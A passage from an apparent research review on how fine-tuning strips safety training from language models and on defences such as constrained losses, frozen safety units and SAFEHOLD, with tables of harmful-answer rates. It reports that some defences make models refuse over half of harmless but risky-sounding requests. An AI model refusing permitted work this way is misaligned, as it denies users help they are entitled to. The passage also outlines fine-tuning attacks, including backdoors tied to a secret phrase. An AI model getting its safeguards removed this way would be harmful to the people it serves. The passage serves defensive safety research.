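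The decision matters more than the assessment. In the version with a judge, Llama trained without the decision line did worse than the original model on the human-written conversations. Leaving out the assessment lowered its performance much less.

### How fine-tuning undoes safety training

A model that recovers well on release may not do so after someone fine-tunes it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small set of harmful examples. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two gradient steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. The fine-tuned model differed most from the original at the first few tokens.

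Harmless data can have a similar, weaker effect. Ten steps of training on conversation summaries raised the harmful rate to 22.1 percent, and more than 600 steps raised it only slightly more, to 25.5 percent. The corresponding rates for training on database queries were 13.6 and 14.9 percent. Qi and colleagues suggest that the cause is a mismatch in how answers begin. A chat model assigns high probability to opening a helpful answer with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help", but these datasets go straight to the answer. The mismatch produces large updates at the first tokens, which may also disrupt the model's refusals.

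### Holding the first tokens in place

If the damage begins at the first tokens, a developer can try to hold them in place. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning loss to

L = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) × ln σ(βₜ × ln(P(yₜ) / P_aligned(yₜ)))

where both probabilities are conditional on the request and the preceding tokens. The gradient at each token is the usual SFT gradient multiplied by

wₜ = 2 / (1 + (P(yₜ) / P_aligned(yₜ))^βₜ)

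At the start, the two probabilities are equal and wₜ is 1, so training proceeds as usual. As a token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model, wₜ shrinks, and a larger βₜ makes it shrink faster. The researchers set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as likely as before, its weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that. Fine-tuning can therefore change the body of an answer fairly freely but soon stops changing its opening.

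The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after ordinary and constrained fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma-1.1, ordinary | Gemma-1.1, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Harm tied to a secret phrase | 90.9 | 10.9 | 82.3 | 1.9 |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
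| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Maths problems | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The constraint made a large difference for harmful data, and it worked because it was strong only at the start of each answer. With βₜ set to 2 at every token, only 0.5 percent of answers were harmful after training on harmful examples. But a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on maths with that setting solved only 2.1 percent of the problems, compared with 41.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Setting βₜ to 0.1 at every token preserved most of the maths ability but gave almost no protection against harmful examples, with 86.2 percent of answers harmful.

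The table overstates the constraint's benefit for harmless data, because constrained training also raised the learning rate gradually over its first ten steps, and ordinary training in this comparison did not. With the same gradual increase, ordinary training on summaries led to 3.8 percent harmful answers, compared with 3.2 percent under the constraint. For database queries, the figures were 3.3 and 3.2 percent. The gradual increase did nothing against harmful examples, where ordinary training still led to 89.4 percent harmful answers. A developer whose users submit only harmless data may therefore need little more than a gradual increase in the learning rate. This fits the researchers' explanation that large early updates cause the damage.

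### Freezing safety-critical units

Another approach is to find the parts of the model that refusals depend on and keep fine-tuning from changing them. Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, observe that a model able to fulfil a harmful request must already have the knowledge to do so. They hypothesise that safety training mainly teaches the model to choose between fulfilling and refusing, and gives it a few standard ways to refuse. Such a simple choice should need only a small part of the network.

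To find that part, they scored neurons and channels by how much their activity varied on safety data and on ordinary data, then removed groups of them. Removing the 1.3 percent of units most specific to safety in Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the rate of harmful answers from 18 to 84 percent when the model had no safety instruction. Average accuracy on general tests fell only from 58.3 to 56.9 percent. About 70 percent of the network consisted of units that contribute to both safety and general ability, which they call complex units.

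This result may still be compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that DPO's effect on toxicity is spread over more than half of a model's neurons, because a behaviour can depend on a few units even if training has changed many. Li and Kim write that safety relies on these units but is not constructed by them.

They then froze units while fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two sets of ordinary instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

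| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Safety units and top 6% of complex units frozen | Safety units and all complex units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.3 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca | 3.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 3.0 | 37.2 | 28.2 | 23.6 |

Freezing helped in every case but never restored the original rate, and it helped Llama-3 much less than Llama-2 on the Alpaca data. Both settings froze far more than the 1.3 percent of units that are safety-critical, and the stronger one froze about 72 percent of Llama-2, so the table doesn't show that protecting the safety-critical units alone is enough.

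Li and Kim argue that their method does more than limit how much of the model changes. With LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, 25.2 percent of Llama-2's answers were harmful after fine-tuning on Alpaca, more than with full fine-tuning. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen units would be a closer comparison. Li and Kim call this training a fine-tuning attack, but the data is harmless, so the table doesn't show how well freezing would work against someone trying to remove the safeguards.

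### Preserving the whole refusal

Protecting only the opening of an answer may not be enough when a model is fine-tuned on harmful data. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on harmful examples and gave it 110 harmful requests. In 83 cases, the answer opened with a refusal and then turned harmful. This happened even in 22 of the 32 cases where the model gave a refusal a probability above 0.9 at the start.

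After fine-tuning, classifiers could still use the internal states of three models to separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, scoring above 0.97 in the later layers (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Yet those models answered 97 to 98 percent of harmful requests in one benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result in Gemma-2. Their classifier still stopped about 90 percent of harmful answers after the model was fine-tuned on harmful data.

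Tian and colleagues designed SAFEHOLD for companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data. The company also trains the model on eight trusted safety examples. On these examples, one part of the loss keeps the full next-token distribution at the start of the answer close to that of a frozen copy of the aligned model. The other part trains the model on every token of a complete refusal. The two parts together worked better than either alone in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

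SAFEHOLD lowered the average attack success rate by 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning, so at most 28 percent of attacks still succeeded. It beat five other defences by 24 to 71 points. Its models also scored 10 points higher on a programming test than the undefended models, though this may be more because training on harmful data damaged the undefended models than because SAFEHOLD improved programming skill.

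The company can't rely on screening customers' data by subject instead. In one of Tian and colleagues' experiments, harmful examples that weren't about programming weakened refusals of malicious coding requests more than examples about code did.

### What the protection costs and who must cooperate

Some of these defences make models refuse far more harmless requests. *ShallowDefend* measured this with XSTest and XSB, two sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous. With the simple reward, Llama's refusals rose from 10.0 to 20.4 percent on XSTest and from 30.0 to 54.4 percent on XSB. Qwen's rose from 7.2 to 26.4 percent on XSTest and from 15.6 to 56.8 percent on XSB. The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as modest, which is hard to accept when both models refuse more than half of the requests in XSB.

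Other reported side effects look smaller, partly because the researchers counted differently. Zhang and colleagues' classifier flagged 0.4 percent of XSTest requests, while the unmodified Gemma refused 14.0 percent. But the 0.4 percent counts only the classifier's warnings, and a model with the classifier attached would still make its usual refusals. SAFEHOLD's average refusal rate on XSTest was 2.7 percent, but its models had just been trained on harmful data, which tends to make a model refuse fewer requests of every kind.

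Defences that act while the model is answering also use extra computation. One check by Zhang and colleagues' classifier takes about 25 milliseconds. SEA needs a reward model in memory. It took 5 to 9 seconds per answer on two data-centre GPUs, about as long as sampling 64 answers and picking the best.

The larger limitation is that many of these methods work only if someone keeps using them. The constrained loss, the freezing of units and SAFEHOLD protect a model only if whoever fine-tunes it uses them, which is realistic for a company that accepts customers' data but runs the training itself. The added marker and SEA, like filters, protect only the service that runs them.

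Recovery examples, adversarial safety alignment, circuit breakers and the training in *ShallowDefend* all change the model's weights, so their value depends on whether the protection survives further training. Researchers have tested this for recovery examples. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Llama-2 on conversation summaries, it answered 2.1 percent of harmful requests, compared with 23.4 percent for the ordinary chat model. But when Zhang and colleagues trained a recovery-trained Gemma-2 on ordinary instructions for just 50 steps, its refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens fell from 90 to 10 percent.

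The two studies used different models and different tests. Qi and colleagues sent harmful requests directly, so a refusal at the start was enough, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model could still recover later in its answer. Further training may therefore erase the late refusals while leaving the opening ones mostly intact. Even the opening refusals often failed after training on harmful data. After training on the same harmful examples, the ordinary Llama-2 gave harmful answers 88.9 percent of the time and the recovery-trained one 55.2 percent.
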